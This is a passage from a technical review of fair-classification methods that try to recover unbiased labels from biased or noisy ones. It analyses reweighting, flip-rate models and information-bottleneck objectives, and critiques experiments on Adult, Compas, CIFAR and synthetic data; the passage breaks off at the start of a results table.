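The calculation also requires that people with the same fair code have the same chance of being qualified, whichever group they belong to. If the code is also independent of group, the same proportion of each group must be qualified. Group-blind prediction therefore gives the right cut-off in the running example partly because "we're all equal" is true there.

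If the features contain clues to an applicant's group, w varies between applicants. The cut-off would be 77% for an applicant who, judging by their file, has a 90% chance of being in the disadvantaged group, and 23% for one with a 10% chance.

Isley and colleagues prove a related result for numerical scores. They measure bias as the average change in a model's prediction when an application is altered to look male rather than female. If the labels contain a distortion that depends only on gender, it adds a bias equal to the difference between the two groups' average distortions, multiplied by how much the alteration changes the estimated probability that the applicant is male. If the representation contains no information about gender, the second factor is zero and the distortion adds no bias.

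In the master's applications, the second factor was 0.91. The researchers had left out explicit demographic fields and converted essays, letters, CVs and transcripts into text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to summarise a text. A simple model could still distinguish male from female applicants almost perfectly, scoring 0.996 out of 1. The researchers then added artificial bias to the scores, up to an average of 2.5 points in favour of men and 2.5 against women. By their formula, the model would inherit about 4.6 points of the 5-point difference.

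Their remedy is to replace the embeddings with hundreds of items from an expert-defined rubric, such as coursework, grades and work experience. A language model scores each application on these items, and the prediction uses only those scores. This reduced group disparities and improved the quality of the admitted cohort, as measured by the original scores. The method relies on the outside assumption that the experts have chosen the right items. If they leave out something relevant that differs between groups, the remaining items can act as stand-ins for it, as in the Amazon example.

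### Assuming that the groups are alike

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the ideal labels satisfy a fairness condition, such as equal positive rates, and that the person assigning the labels tries to be accurate despite a bias. More precisely, the observed label probabilities are as close as possible to the ideal ones, measured by KL divergence, given a certain amount of bias. For equal positive rates, this implies that

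odds(ỹ = 1|x,a) = cₐ · odds(y* = 1|x,a),

where the odds are the probability of a positive label divided by the probability of a negative one, and cₐ is a constant for each group.

Because the distortion has this form, reweighting the examples can undo it. The method trains a classifier, compares each group's positive rate with the overall rate, and gives positive examples more weight in groups whose rate is lower. It repeats these steps until the rates match. Jiang and Nachum prove that, with the correct weights, training on the biased labels is equivalent to training on the ideal labels with a somewhat different mix of inputs.

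Unlike the weight in the 2022 objective, these weights do not change the data when the groups already have equal positive rates. For example, if the record were accurate and 20% of each group were qualified, the cut-off would stay at 0.5.

This method works best when an evaluator's prejudice mainly affects borderline candidates. Changing the odds by a constant factor, for example, has little effect on someone almost certain to be qualified. In the running example, however, even the strongest disadvantaged applicant has a 40% chance of a wrong label. Zhang and colleagues (2023) test both kinds of error, using label-flip rates that depend on the group and flips that are more likely near the decision boundary.

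Choi and colleagues also assume that the ideal label is independent of the group, but they let each group have its own flip rates in both directions, provided these do not depend on the features. They fit the model with expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden labels and updating the model's probabilities.

The next table shows the results of both methods on the example with the test. The numbers are chances of being qualified. The ranges for Choi and colleagues cover every solution that meets their assumptions and fits the data perfectly, except those that swap the two classes.

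| Group and test result | True chance, biased record | True chance, accurate record | Jiang and Nachum | Choi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disadvantaged, passed | 80% | 48% | 72% | 60–100% |
| Disadvantaged, failed | 20% | 12% | 28% | 0–25% |
| Privileged, passed | 80% | 88% | 72% | 75–100% |
| Privileged, failed | 20% | 52% | 28% | 0–40% |

If the record is biased, both methods lead to the right decisions. Jiang and Nachum's method works despite assuming the wrong kind of error, because equal positive rates are enough to put everyone on the correct side of one half. Choi and colleagues' assumptions leave the flip rates uncertain, but every solution in the range accepts those who passed and rejects those who failed. If the record is accurate, both methods give the same answers as before, which are now wrong.

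All the solutions in Choi and colleagues' range fit the data equally well, so the result depends on where the fitting starts. They start with the hidden label equal to the observed one, which makes the model less likely to swap the classes. In their experiments, this recovered the flip rates better than a random start.

The method was tested on synthetic data in which half of each group had a positive fair label. In the minority, 20% of the positive cases were recorded as negative and 10% of the negative cases as positive. In the majority, these rates were 10% and 40%. The method's average accuracy on the fair labels was about 17 percentage points higher than that of a logistic regression with a fairness constraint. This is the method's best case, since the data satisfied both of its assumptions.

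The evidence offered from real data is how well the model fits and how closely its hidden labels agree with the recorded ones. The model always fits at least as well as one that makes the recorded label itself independent of the group, but this only rules out equal positive rates across groups in the recorded labels. It is not evidence that the fair label is independent of the group, because a model that treats the recorded difference as real could fit equally well.

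Jiang and Nachum also tested their method on data whose true labels they knew. They relabelled 20% of the training images in MNIST as the digit 2, then required the classifier to predict a 2 for 10% of images, which is the true rate. Accuracy on clean test labels was 96.2%, compared with 88.2% without a correction and 97.9% after training on clean labels. On Adult, they could test only against the recorded labels, and the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5% as the method brought the groups' positive rates together. That rise is a real loss of accuracy if the recorded labels are correct, but if they are biased, some of the new errors may be correct predictions.

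*Don't Throw it Away!* makes the same independence assumption for university admissions, where the ideal label is a student's potential and the observed label is the grades earned after admission. Rejected applicants never receive grades, so most of the data may have no label. The paper's method, FairAll, trains a variational autoencoder on both labelled and unlabelled applicants. Like VFAE, it gives the decoder the sensitive attribute.

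Under the paper's assumptions, the information the code holds about the features and the observed label, given the group, is

I(z;x,ỹ|a) = H(y*) + H(noise) − Δ,

where Δ is the error from imperfect training. The paper concludes that z captures the ideal label, up to the effects of noise and training error. However, the equation gives only a total. If the ideal label has 1 bit of entropy and the noise has 9, a code that loses 1 bit in training could lose the entire ideal label and keep all of the noise. The theory also assumes that the features and the observed label together determine the ideal label exactly. The example with the test violates this, because some of the disadvantaged applicants who passed and are listed as unqualified are qualified and others are not.

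FairAll worked well on synthetic data that followed the paper's causal assumptions. It started from a policy that gave labels to only about 10–18% of applicants. After 200 rounds of decisions and retraining, it came close to the best fair policy in fairness and usefulness as measured by the observed labels. A version that skipped the initial training on unlabelled data was less fair and more erratic. Measured against the ideal label, the full method was about as useful as an unconstrained policy that discriminated much more.

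Unlabelled applications help a model learn how features vary within each group, but the model can't use them to tell a biased record from an accurate one, because the features are the same in both cases. The paper acknowledges that the ideal label may not be independent of the group in practice, depending on what it represents.

*The two information bottleneck objectives.* Zhang and colleagues do not directly require equal positive rates across groups, but full independence between the two codes produces equal rates if s captures the group. The 2022 paper calls a prediction that is independent of the group a fair label.

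The experiments define the ideal label differently, treating the original labels in Adult as ideal and flipping some of them to create the observed labels. The original labels have a ΔDP of 0.20 between men and women, so any label with a ΔDP of zero must disagree with them for at least about 6.5% of people. A model that reproduced these ideal labels perfectly would have to leave some group information in z. With a finite weight on independence, training can preserve part of the difference between groups, but neither objective specifies how much to keep.

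### Assuming how the errors arise

Another option is to make assumptions about the labeling errors but not about each group's true rate of positives. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) considers data in which one group's labels are accurate but some of the other group's positives are labeled negative. It shows that, under certain conditions, the classifier with the fewest errors on the biased labels, among those that satisfy equal opportunity, is also the best classifier for the ideal labels.

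This works because the recorded positives in the disadvantaged group are a random sample of that group's true positives. A classifier therefore accepts the same share of recorded positives as of true positives, so the equal opportunity gap can be measured correctly from a biased record. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, which cannot be measured correctly from that record. In the one-sided version of the running example, a perfect classifier would accept the 100 qualified applicants who are recorded as unqualified. Its false positive rate would appear to be 29% in the disadvantaged group and zero in the other, so it would violate the constraint. The paper finds demographic parity inadequate as well.

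The guarantee for equal opportunity depends on the label errors going in only one direction. In the original running example, a perfect classifier has an equal opportunity gap of 0.29 when measured against the recorded labels, so the constraint would rule it out.

The paper also considers reweighting the disadvantaged group's positives until their ratio to the negatives matches the other group's. In the one-sided example, this multiplies their weight by 7/3 and moves the cut-off for disadvantaged applicants from 83% to exactly 50%. If only 20% of each group were qualified, the cut-off would be 59%, which is much closer to 50% than the 20% that the 2022 weight would give. This method needs the true ratios to be equal, because otherwise it removes a real difference between the groups.

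*ProbLog4Fairness* handles errors in both directions and groups that really differ, provided the user supplies the flip rates. In the test example, a user who entered the correct 40% rates would recover the 80% and 20% chances for both groups. If the record were accurate, the user could enter zeros to leave it unchanged. The user therefore has to decide whether the record is biased, perhaps using evidence from outside the data.

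In a synthetic test where the groups truly differed, the method came close to the accuracy and group difference of a model trained on clean labels. The fairness methods it was compared with incorrectly pushed the difference towards zero. Another test fixed the true bias probability at 0.3 and varied the assumed value. Accuracy was highest when the assumed value was correct, and small errors in it had little effect.

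In the running example, if the true flip rate in the disadvantaged group is ρ and the user enters ρ′, the cut-off for that group becomes

0.5(1 − ρ′) / (1 − ρ).

If the true flip rate is 40%, entering 20% gives a cut-off of 67%, and entering 50% gives 42%. Re-examining 100 disadvantaged applicants to establish their ideal labels would identify about 50 qualified ones, enough to estimate the flip rate to within about 14 percentage points. The resulting cut-off would usually fall between 39% and 61%.

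The most realistic test of *ProbLog4Fairness* used data on 856 students whose exam results were known. In an earlier study, researchers had primed annotators to be biased against male students and asked them to predict who would pass. Training on those predictions with estimated flip rates did better on the real exam results than the competing fairness methods, but worse than training on the real results. When the methods were evaluated against the annotators' predictions instead, the competing methods appeared to do better.

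A simpler program, which assumed that annotators never wrongly predicted a pass, did better still. Only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed, so the estimates for that kind of error may have been poor. The method can also fail when the program leaves out a cause of the errors. In a collection of celebrity photographs, errors in labelling whether a mouth was slightly open were related to smiling, blurry images and high cheekbones. Correcting for all three worked much better than correcting for any one alone.

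## What the experiments on Adult, Compas and synthetic data found

The student data included real exam results for checking predictions. Adult and Compas have only one set of labels, so in both papers Zhang and colleagues treated those labels as ideal and flipped some of them to create biased training data, leaving the test labels unchanged. A model does well in these experiments if it recovers the original labels after training on corrupted ones.

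### Flips in the training data

Zhang and colleagues (2022) flipped each positive label in the protected group to negative with probability ρ, and each negative label in the privileged group to positive with the same probability, raising ρ from 0 to 0.45. Zhang and colleagues (2023) also flipped labels by group, at rates from 10% to 40%, and added a test in which flips were more likely near the decision boundary. Each result is an average over ten random splits, with 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing. Neither paper describes a separate validation set for choosing the weights. The 2022 runs used a larger β when ρ was high, but someone working with real data would not know ρ.

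Besides Adult and Compas, both papers use a synthetic dataset of 10,800 points with two features, drawn from one Gaussian for each class. The original labels have a ΔDP of 0.20 between men and women in Adult, 0.15 between Black and white defendants in Compas, and 0.02 in the synthetic data. (The appendices of both papers give 0.2 for the synthetic data but call it very low, so this is probably a misprint.)

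In Adult, a flip rate of 40% corrupts only about a fifth of the training labels, because only low-income labels flip for men and only high-income labels flip for women. About 5,100 men gain a high-income label, while about 400 women lose one, since only 11% of the women had one to begin with. The share of men with a high recorded income rises from 31% to 59%, and the share of women falls from 11% to 7%. These estimates use the income rates reported by Ceccon and colleagues and assume that the 2023 flips follow the 2022 rule. The experiment is supposed to represent discrimination against women, but it mostly tests whether a model can ignore false high-income labels among men.

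The imbalance is greater when the protected group is Black women and everyone else counts as privileged. By the same arithmetic, a 40% flip rate corrupts about 28% of the training labels, but only about 50 of those labels belong to Black women.

Neither paper states whether a positive label in Compas means that someone reoffended. If it does, the flips remove recorded offences from Black defendants and add them to white defendants, which is the opposite of the usual concern about arrest data. ΔDP is an absolute value, so it would not show the direction of the bias.

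### The baselines

Both papers compare their models with an ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE) and with two fair ones, VFAE and FFVAE. These methods produce codes, so they need a separate classifier, which learns from the flipped labels. VFAE also uses those labels to train its code.

The 2023 paper adds two methods for learning from noisy labels. The first is CORES2, from *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020). It trains a classifier with an extra term that encourages confident predictions, but no fairness term, and repeatedly sets aside the examples with the largest losses as probably mislabelled.

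The other is Group Peer Loss, from *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020), which is designed for flip rates that depend on group and true label. For each example, it subtracts a multiple of the loss on a mismatched pair, which combines one random person's features with the label of another from the same group. This discourages a model from just predicting the more common label. The method also rescales each group's loss using the group's estimated flip rates and imposes equalised odds. It does not try to make ΔDP small.

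Wang and colleagues found that the multiplier strongly affects the results, with 0.3 working best on Adult. Zhang and colleagues do not report the value they used. With Group Peer Loss on Adult, they got 74.3% accuracy at the highest flip rate, close to the 75.1% Wang and colleagues got with estimated flip rates when the true flip rates averaged 38%. But on Compas they got 56.8%, while Wang and colleagues got 65.3% with different flip rates and a lower average of 28%.

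Both comparisons omit B-FARL, an earlier method by Zhang's team that also tries to learn hidden fair labels. *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (2021) introduced B-FARL and compared it with CORES2 and Group Peer Loss. In that comparison, B-FARL generally predicted better than the other methods as label bias increased.

### Results at a 40% flip rate

The next table gives accuracy and ΔDP from the 2023 paper at the highest flip rate.

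| Method | Synthetic | Adult (gender) | Compas (race) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VAE | 79.7%, 0.23 | 75.4%, 0.42 | 65.7%, 0.23 |
| VFAE | 79.1%, 0.25 | 77.7%, 0.49 | 63.6%, 0.24 |
| FFVAE | 80.0%, 0.23 | 76.3%, 0.37 | 66.3%, 0.22 |
| CORES2 | 85.3%, 0.08 | 79.4%, 0.20 | 66.3%, 0.18 |
| Group Peer Loss | 83.4%, 0.04 | 74.3%, 0.20 | 56.8%, 0.09 |
| Classifier retrained on the fair code | 84.6%, 0.05 | 74.8%, 0.33 | 65.9%, 0.23 |
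| Learned label | 85.7%, 0.03 | 80.9%, 0.19 | 66.5%, 0.22 |

The learned label has the highest accuracy on all three datasets. It clearly beats the autoencoders on the synthetic data, where it loses about one percentage point compared with training on clean labels, while the ordinary VAE loses 6.5. Its lead over CORES2 is much smaller, at 0.4 points on the synthetic data, 1.5 on Adult and 0.2 on Compas. The Compas lead is far smaller than the standard deviation across splits, which is 1.6 points for the learned label and 3.8 for CORES2.

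About a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everybody would have an accuracy of about 75% and a ΔDP of zero. The learned label is about six points more accurate than this baseline. Group Peer Loss and the classifier retrained on the fair code are no more accurate than the baseline.

### The learned label and the retrained classifier

The methods in the last two rows for Adult use the same fair code z. The learned label ŷ reaches 80.9% accuracy with a ΔDP of 0.19, but a logistic regression fitted to z and the biased labels reaches only 74.8%, with a ΔDP of 0.33.

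This shows that a classifier trained on a supposedly fair code can still be unfair. With Adult's group sizes, a ΔDP of 0.33 implies that z and gender share at least 0.07 bits of information, out of a possible 0.91, and the logistic regression can fit the biased labels better by using that information.

Zhang and colleagues (2023) also plot the codes in two dimensions. The codes for men and women form a visible pattern without the information bottleneck terms and appear mixed with them. The mixing is incomplete, because the retrained classifier still detects a gender difference in z that the plot does not show. Another plot divides cleanly into two clusters when coloured by the learned label. This is weak evidence that the label is correct, because the model computes the label from z.

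The contrast depends heavily on the flip rate. At 10%, 20% and 30%, the two methods differ by at most one point of accuracy and 0.02 in ΔDP. The cut-off may partly explain the sudden change between 30% and 40%. A classifier that could identify men from z and fitted their recorded labels would predict a positive label for any man whose true chance of a high income exceeded 29% at a 30% flip rate, but only 17% at 40%.

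The learned label can avoid this shift because a decoder maps it to ỹ. The decoder can learn that a negative ŷ often comes with a positive record, whereas the logistic regression has to predict the record itself. Some of the learned label's advantage could therefore come from the decoder rather than from the sensitive code s. Comparing the two rows cannot separate these explanations.

### Which ΔDP counts as success

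On Adult, the learned label's ΔDP stays between 0.17 and 0.19 at every flip rate. Zhang and colleagues (2023) count this as a success because it is close to the original labels' 0.20. Elsewhere, they describe a lower ΔDP as a smaller fairness violation, which implies that a model should remove the difference between men and women rather than restore it to its original level.

The penalty κI(z;s) encourages the codes z to be independent of s. A result near 0.20 therefore means that the model recovers the original labels partly because its codes are not fully separated.

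CORES2 has no fairness mechanism, yet its ΔDP on Adult stays between 0.17 and 0.20, so a ΔDP near 0.20 is not evidence that the information bottleneck terms produced it.

The equal opportunity gap is a better test here, since a model that reproduced the original labels perfectly would have a gap of zero. At a 40% flip rate on Adult, the gap is 0.10 for the learned label, 0.12 for Group Peer Loss and 0.20 for CORES2. The learned label has the smallest gap at every flip rate except 30%, where VFAE's is 0.01 smaller. These results are captioned as boundary-dependent flips, but the accuracies are identical to those in the main table of group-dependent results, so the caption is probably wrong.

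The results on Compas are less favourable. The learned label gives the highest accuracy at all four flip rates, but its ΔDP ranges from 0.21 to 0.24, compared with 0.17 to 0.18 for CORES2 and 0.09 to 0.15 for Group Peer Loss. The original labels have a ΔDP of 0.15, so the learned label increases the difference between the groups. Its equal opportunity gap, 0.17 to 0.19, is also larger than that of CORES2 at every flip rate.

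Zhang and colleagues attribute Group Peer Loss's low ΔDP to poor predictions. This is plausible at a 40% flip rate, where the method's accuracy is 56.8%, barely above the roughly 54% that a constant prediction would get. Poor predictions do not explain the result for CORES2, which has a lower ΔDP than the learned label and almost the same accuracy.

On Adult, with Black women as the protected group, the learned label reaches 80.0% accuracy at a 40% flip rate, with a ΔDP of 0.20. CORES2 reaches 77.9% with the same ΔDP, and the ordinary VAE reaches 66.9% with a ΔDP of 0.34. At flip rates of 20% and 30%, both noisy-label methods have a lower ΔDP than the learned label, although the paper describes the learned label's ΔDP as the lowest in this setting.

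### Errors near the decision boundary

In another test on Adult, the chance that a label is flipped is inversely proportional to the person's distance from the decision boundary. This is more realistic in one respect, since evaluators make more mistakes on borderline cases. The learned label's accuracy falls from 83.5% at 10% corruption to 81.2% at 40%, but stays above that of every other method throughout. At 40%, CORES2 reaches 79.1%, the ordinary VAE 79.6%, and Group Peer Loss, which assumes that flips depend only on group and label, 76.4%. VFAE does worst, at 75.1%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its use of the observed labels when learning the code.

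Zhang and colleagues (2023) find that most baselines do better here than with group-dependent flips, probably because the flipping rule, as described, does not depend on the group. Error rates will differ between men and women only to the extent that one group lies closer to the boundary. The ordinary VAE's ΔDP stays at 0.15 to 0.16 at every flip rate, so the corruption seems to have added little bias against women. The test is therefore better evidence of robustness to errors on difficult cases than of robustness to label bias.

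### The ablation and the main table

Both papers report an ablation on Adult, removing parts of the model to find out what each contributes. The 2023 paper's ablation uses a 40% flip rate, as in the last column of its main results. The next table compares the two ablations on accuracy and ΔDP.

| Terms in the loss | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All terms | 83.83%, 0.16 | 83.8%, 0.2 |
| Autoencoder only | 80.50%, 0.28 | 80.5%, 0.3 |
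| Autoencoder and the terms for ŷ | 79.22%, 0.33 | 79.2%, 0.3 |
| Autoencoder and prediction of ỹ from s | 78.51%, 0.06 | 78.5%, 0.1 |

Taken at face value, the ablation shows that adding either the terms for ŷ or the prediction from s alone lowers accuracy, while adding both raises it by 3.3 points. Prediction from s alone also brings ΔDP close to zero, so that partial model is better than the full one on demographic parity, even though it recovers the original labels less well.

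However, the full model's accuracy is 83.8% in the 2023 ablation but 80.9% in the main table, under what the paper describes as the same condition. Accuracy also never exceeds 80.9% in a separate sweep over β at the same flip rate. If 80.9% is correct, the full model is only 0.4 points more accurate than the autoencoder without the bottleneck terms, although its ΔDP is still lower.

A lower flip rate in the ablation would not easily explain the difference, since 83.8% is higher than any accuracy the learned label reaches on Adult in the main gender results, including 82.7% with 10% flips. The autoencoder-only model is also surprisingly accurate, scoring 80.5% in the ablation, while FFVAE, which has a similar design, scores 76.3% in the main table. Different weights, splits or final classifiers could account for some of this.

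Rounding the 2022 figures gives the 2023 figures in all four rows. This is unsurprising for the autoencoder alone and for the autoencoder with prediction from s, since those parts of the loss barely changed between the papers. The match is harder to explain in the other two rows, because the 2023 paper removed the weighted classifier and added a penalty for compressing ŷ, which changed both the full loss and the terms for ŷ.

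The team may have carried the earlier figures over, or the two versions may happen to perform alike. However, the standard deviations changed for two rows, from 0.02 to 1.1 points for the full model and from 0.23 to 1.3 for the autoencoder. This could reflect new runs or a different calculation.

Another figure in the preprint supports the first explanation, though the evidence is only circumstantial. Without its weighted classifier, the 2022 model scored 80.75%, which is close to the main result of 80.9% for the 2023 model, which also lacks that classifier. This is consistent with 83.8% belonging to the older objective. Zhang and colleagues have published code for the 2023 model, so rerunning the ablation could show which explanation is right.

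### What artificial flips can show

Artificial flips are useful mainly because the experimenter knows exactly which labels are wrong. For this type of corruption, the learned label recovers the original labels better than classifiers trained on ordinary or supposedly fair codes do. But the original labels may themselves be biased, so the results don't establish that the learned label recovers what an unbiased process would have recorded.

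Adult's labels can record income accurately and still reflect discrimination in pay or promotion. Reoffending in Compas usually means a new arrest, and Ceccon and colleagues point out that policing that targets poorer neighbourhoods biases such data against Black Americans. They call their own test sets "unbiased" only in the sense that they added no bias to them.

Bias in the original labels can reverse the ranking of methods. If the ideal labels in Adult had equal positive rates for men and women, a model that recovered them perfectly would lose at least 6.5 points of accuracy in these tests, while one that corrected only the artificial flips would have perfect accuracy.

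Wang and colleagues ran Group Peer Loss on the original labels without adding any flips. The difference in error rates between groups fell from 4.5% to 1.9% on the Compas arrest data, but rose from 0.5% to 3.8% on Adult. They suggest that the arrest labels may contain more human bias than the Adult labels. The results are weak evidence for this, because they measured the differences against the same doubtful labels, and the difference on Adult was already close to zero. They acknowledge that they relied on artificial corruption because suitable real datasets were unavailable.

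The results also depend on how the labels are flipped. Equal and opposite flips favour group-blind models when the groups are about the same size. Real errors may go in one direction or depend on details of a person's record. Both papers adapt their flips from a 2019 experiment by Wick and colleagues, which *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines. That experiment also injected selection bias, where the data contain an unrepresentative mix of people. Reweighting the examples corrected selection bias but not label bias, so a method that corrects one artificial bias may not correct another.

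No independent replication of either model seems to have appeared. The team's later paper, *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (2024), again uses artificial flips of 20% and 40%, but on photographs of faces. One task is to predict whether a person is wearing heavy make-up, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The image baselines are methods for choosing training examples, such as uniform sampling, so the comparison does not test the 2023 results.

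Datasets with both biased and unbiased labels would provide a stronger test. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for fairness methods, trained several methods on biased labels of school performance and scored them against both sets of labels. Accuracy fell as fairness increased when measured on the biased labels, but the two rose together on the unbiased labels. The methods with the better trade-off on the biased labels also did worse on the unbiased ones. Zhang and colleagues avoid scoring their models on the flipped labels, but if the original labels of Adult and Compas are biased, their rankings could be misleading in the same way.

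## Objectives that use noise rates or separate clean from noisy labels

Two methods from 2025 use information that the 2022 and 2023 objectives do not. LaT-IB uses a rule to select training examples whose labels are probably correct, and CMI-REG takes a transition matrix for each group as input. LaT-IB addresses label errors in general and ignores groups, but its design resembles that of Zhang, Zhou and colleagues in adding a second code to the bottleneck to absorb the errors.

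### Why compression does not filter out wrong labels

An information bottleneck rewards a code for predicting the label, even when the label is wrong. Compression doesn't help, because wrong labels don't take more information to encode than correct ones.

If a training set has ten equally common classes, and half the labels are each replaced with a class drawn at random from all ten, 55% of the recorded labels will be correct on average. The next table compares three codes a network could learn for the training images.

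| Code | Information about the image | Information about the recorded label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True class | 3.32 bits | 0.90 bits |
| Recorded class | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Constant | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The first two codes have the same compression penalty, but the recorded class has the larger reward, so the true class does not score best at any compression weight.

A network can use the recorded class as a code only by memorising its training set, since random label errors are not visible in the image. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Compressing Features for Learning with Noisy Labels*, also conclude that the ordinary bottleneck may not work here, but for a different reason. The original theory assumes that the code gets information about the label only through the input. Under this assumption, I(z;ỹ) cannot exceed I(x;z), so reducing I(x;z) limits overfitting. They argue that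 the assumption fails because noisy labels have no clear causal link to the input, so a code could have a small I(x;z) and still fit the errors.

The causal part of this argument is unconvincing. If an encoder computes its code from x alone, the assumption holds for any new example, whatever produced the label. It fails for training examples because the encoder's weights depend on their labels. Even where the assumption holds, the limit is too loose to help, since a 3.32-bit code can encode the recorded labels perfectly.

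Chen and colleagues drop the penalty on I(x;z) and randomly mask features during training. They use either dropout, which removes features independently, or nested dropout, which keeps only the first k features for a random k, so that the most useful information collects in the first few. Masking still compresses, because it limits how much information the code can carry, but they set its strength using held-out examples with clean labels. On ANIMAL-10N, a set of animal photographs with about 8% wrong labels, dropout raised accuracy from 79.4% to 81.6%. The nested dropout models did best with fewer than 1% of their 4,096 features. Combining dropout with co-teaching, in which two networks choose low-loss examples for each other, raised accuracy to 84.5%, compared with 82.2% for co-teaching alone.

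Dropout alone may only delay memorisation. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with 80% wrong labels. The networks with dropout or weight decay, which keeps the weights small, soon matched more than 20% of the training labels. Only 20% of the labels were correct, so this suggests the networks had memorised some of the wrong ones.

Some evidence also favours bottlenecks. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, reports that models trained to keep only the minimum necessary information are less prone to several common failures, including memorising random labels. This is compatible with the table, which shows only which code scores best, because a noisy, compressed code could still make memorising harder for a real network.

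Memorisation is easier to detect in the weights. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) found that fitting completely random labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, added about 3 nats of information to the weights per image, compared with the 2.3 nats needed to specify one of ten classes. A general rule needs no extra information for each additional image, so a penalty on the weights, unlike a penalty on the code, can distinguish a rule from memorised labels.

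The same distinction complicates measuring memorisation. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measures how strongly a network's predictions depend on the recorded labels once the true labels are known. This detects memorisation that a count of repeated errors would miss, because with three or more classes a network can encode every error without repeating any. Under label bias, though, the measure would also respond to discrimination. In the running example, a label that is positive only for qualified privileged applicants shares 0.12 bits with ỹ given y*, even though it follows a simple rule and involves no memorisation of individual records.

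### A test of the variational bottleneck

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced LaT-IB in *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* after testing the variational bottleneck of Alemi and colleagues on CIFAR-10. With 40% asymmetric noise, which changes labels to a similar class, the bottleneck scored 73.8% and a plain network scored 77.8%. With 50% symmetric noise, which replaces labels at random, the bottleneck scored 10.0%, no better than guessing, while the plain network scored 79.4%.

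The paper's appendix instead gives the bottleneck scores of 79.3% and 72.6% at these noise levels. The 73.8% figure also matches the bottleneck's score on another set of labels, so it may have ended up in the wrong table. If the appendix is right, the bottleneck did slightly better than the plain network under asymmetric noise and worse under symmetric noise.

The 10% score comes from a run with a compression weight of 0.01. Huang and colleagues say the bottleneck fails to train at that weight. The failure looks like a collapse to a constant code rather than memorisation. Symmetric noise makes a collapse more likely because it cuts the reward for encoding the true class from 3.32 bits to 0.90. At a weight of 0.01, a KL term of 90 bits would cancel the reduced reward, compared with 332 bits if the labels were correct. A term of 90 bits is plausible, since Alemi and colleagues had KL terms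 that large on MNIST.

An information bottleneck method for graphs gives better evidence of a model fitting wrong labels. Its accuracy on Cora, a network of academic papers linked by citations, fell from 69.5% after 20 passes through the data to 55.1% after 100, with 40% label noise. Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to the model gradually fitting the noisy labels.

### Two codes for clean and noisy labels

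LaT-IB has two encoders, which turn an input x into a clean code u and a noise code v. One decoder predicts the label from either code. With δ and ω for the weights, training minimises

−I(ỹ;u,v) + δI(x;u,v) + ωI(u;v|ỹ).

Together, the codes should predict the recorded label and retain little else about the input. They should also be independent of each other among examples with the same recorded label.

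Swapping u and v leaves this objective unchanged, so it doesn't determine which code is the clean one. Huang and colleagues therefore require u to share little information with the noisy labels and v to share little with the clean ones. In the objectives of Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, the decoder that recovers the sensitive attribute from s similarly distinguishes the two codes by giving them different functions.

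The independence term would penalise the correct split in the running example. If u held qualification and v held group membership, u and v would be independent overall but would share 0.12 bits of information given ỹ. The penalty I(z;s) in the 2022 and 2023 objectives would be zero for the same split.

None of the three terms can be computed directly, so LaT-IB substitutes the following:

- *Prediction.* I(ỹ;u,v) is at least as large as the information in either code alone, and a cross-entropy gives a lower bound on each. The loss takes the smaller of the two cross-entropies for each example.
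- *Compression.* I(x;u,v) is at most I(x;u) + I(x;v), and each of these gets the usual upper bound from a fixed Gaussian.
- *Separation.* A discriminator estimates this term, as in FactorVAE.

Taking the smaller cross-entropy for each example makes the prediction bound invalid. With two classes, the prediction from u could always be "qualified" and the prediction from v always "unqualified". One of the two would be right for each applicant, so the loss would be zero even though neither code contained any information. A valid bound would average each cross-entropy over all the examples before choosing the smaller. Huang and colleagues found a different problem when they applied the loss to images, where the two encoders tended to produce identical outputs. Their image version trains both encoders on examples where the two predictions agree.

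They also prove that minimising I(x;u,v) − I(ỹ;u,v) limits how much information the codes retain about any part of the input that is independent of the recorded label. Under label bias, group membership is not independent of the recorded label, so the result does not cover it.

### Picking out clean examples

Training has three phases, starting with a warm-up in which the clean encoder learns from all the recorded labels. Earlier studies found that networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, so the encoder should learn mostly correct patterns during a short warm-up.

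The second phase, knowledge injection, sorts the examples into three sets. Within each recorded class, a selector ranks examples by how badly the clean code predicts their labels and by how far apart their two codes are. Examples low on both measures count as clean, those high on both count as noisy, and the rest are uncertain. The model's confidence in its predictions is a further check. The clean encoder then trains on the clean set and the noise encoder on the noisy set, while the loss pushes the two codes apart. For uncertain examples, both encoders train on the model's own predictions, and the loss pulls the two codes together.

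The last phase, robust training, uses the full objective. For images, it also gradually blends the recorded labels with the model's predictions.

This selection could go wrong under label bias. Suppose that in the running example the network learns during warm-up to predict the record from group membership alone. Among applicants listed as unqualified, the disadvantaged ones then have a loss of 0.51 bits and the privileged ones 1.74 bits. The selector would therefore take its clean examples from the disadvantaged applicants, even though 29% of their labels are wrong, and its noisy examples from the privileged applicants, whose labels are all correct. If the network had instead learned to predict from qualification alone, correct labels would have a loss of 0.32 bits and wrong ones 2.32 bits, and the selector would separate them perfectly.

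The example weight in the 2022 objective is based on the opposite intuition, that a label is more suspect when the sensitive code predicts it well. Either rule can be right, depending on whether the prediction relies on qualification or group membership.

On Cora with 40% noise, the clean encoder matched about 65% of the training labels, close to the share that were correct. But the noise encoder gradually fitted all the labels, including the correct ones, so the noise code did not specialise in errors as intended.

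### Results with human labelling errors

CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N contain the CIFAR photographs with labels from human annotators. CIFAR-10N has several sets of labels, from an aggregate set with 9% errors to a "worst" set with 40%. The next table gives test accuracy for LaT-IB, a variational bottleneck, and two methods that clean the labels before training a variational bottleneck on them.

| Method | CIFAR-10N, aggregate | CIFAR-10N, worst | CIFAR-100N | ANIMAL-10N |
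| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
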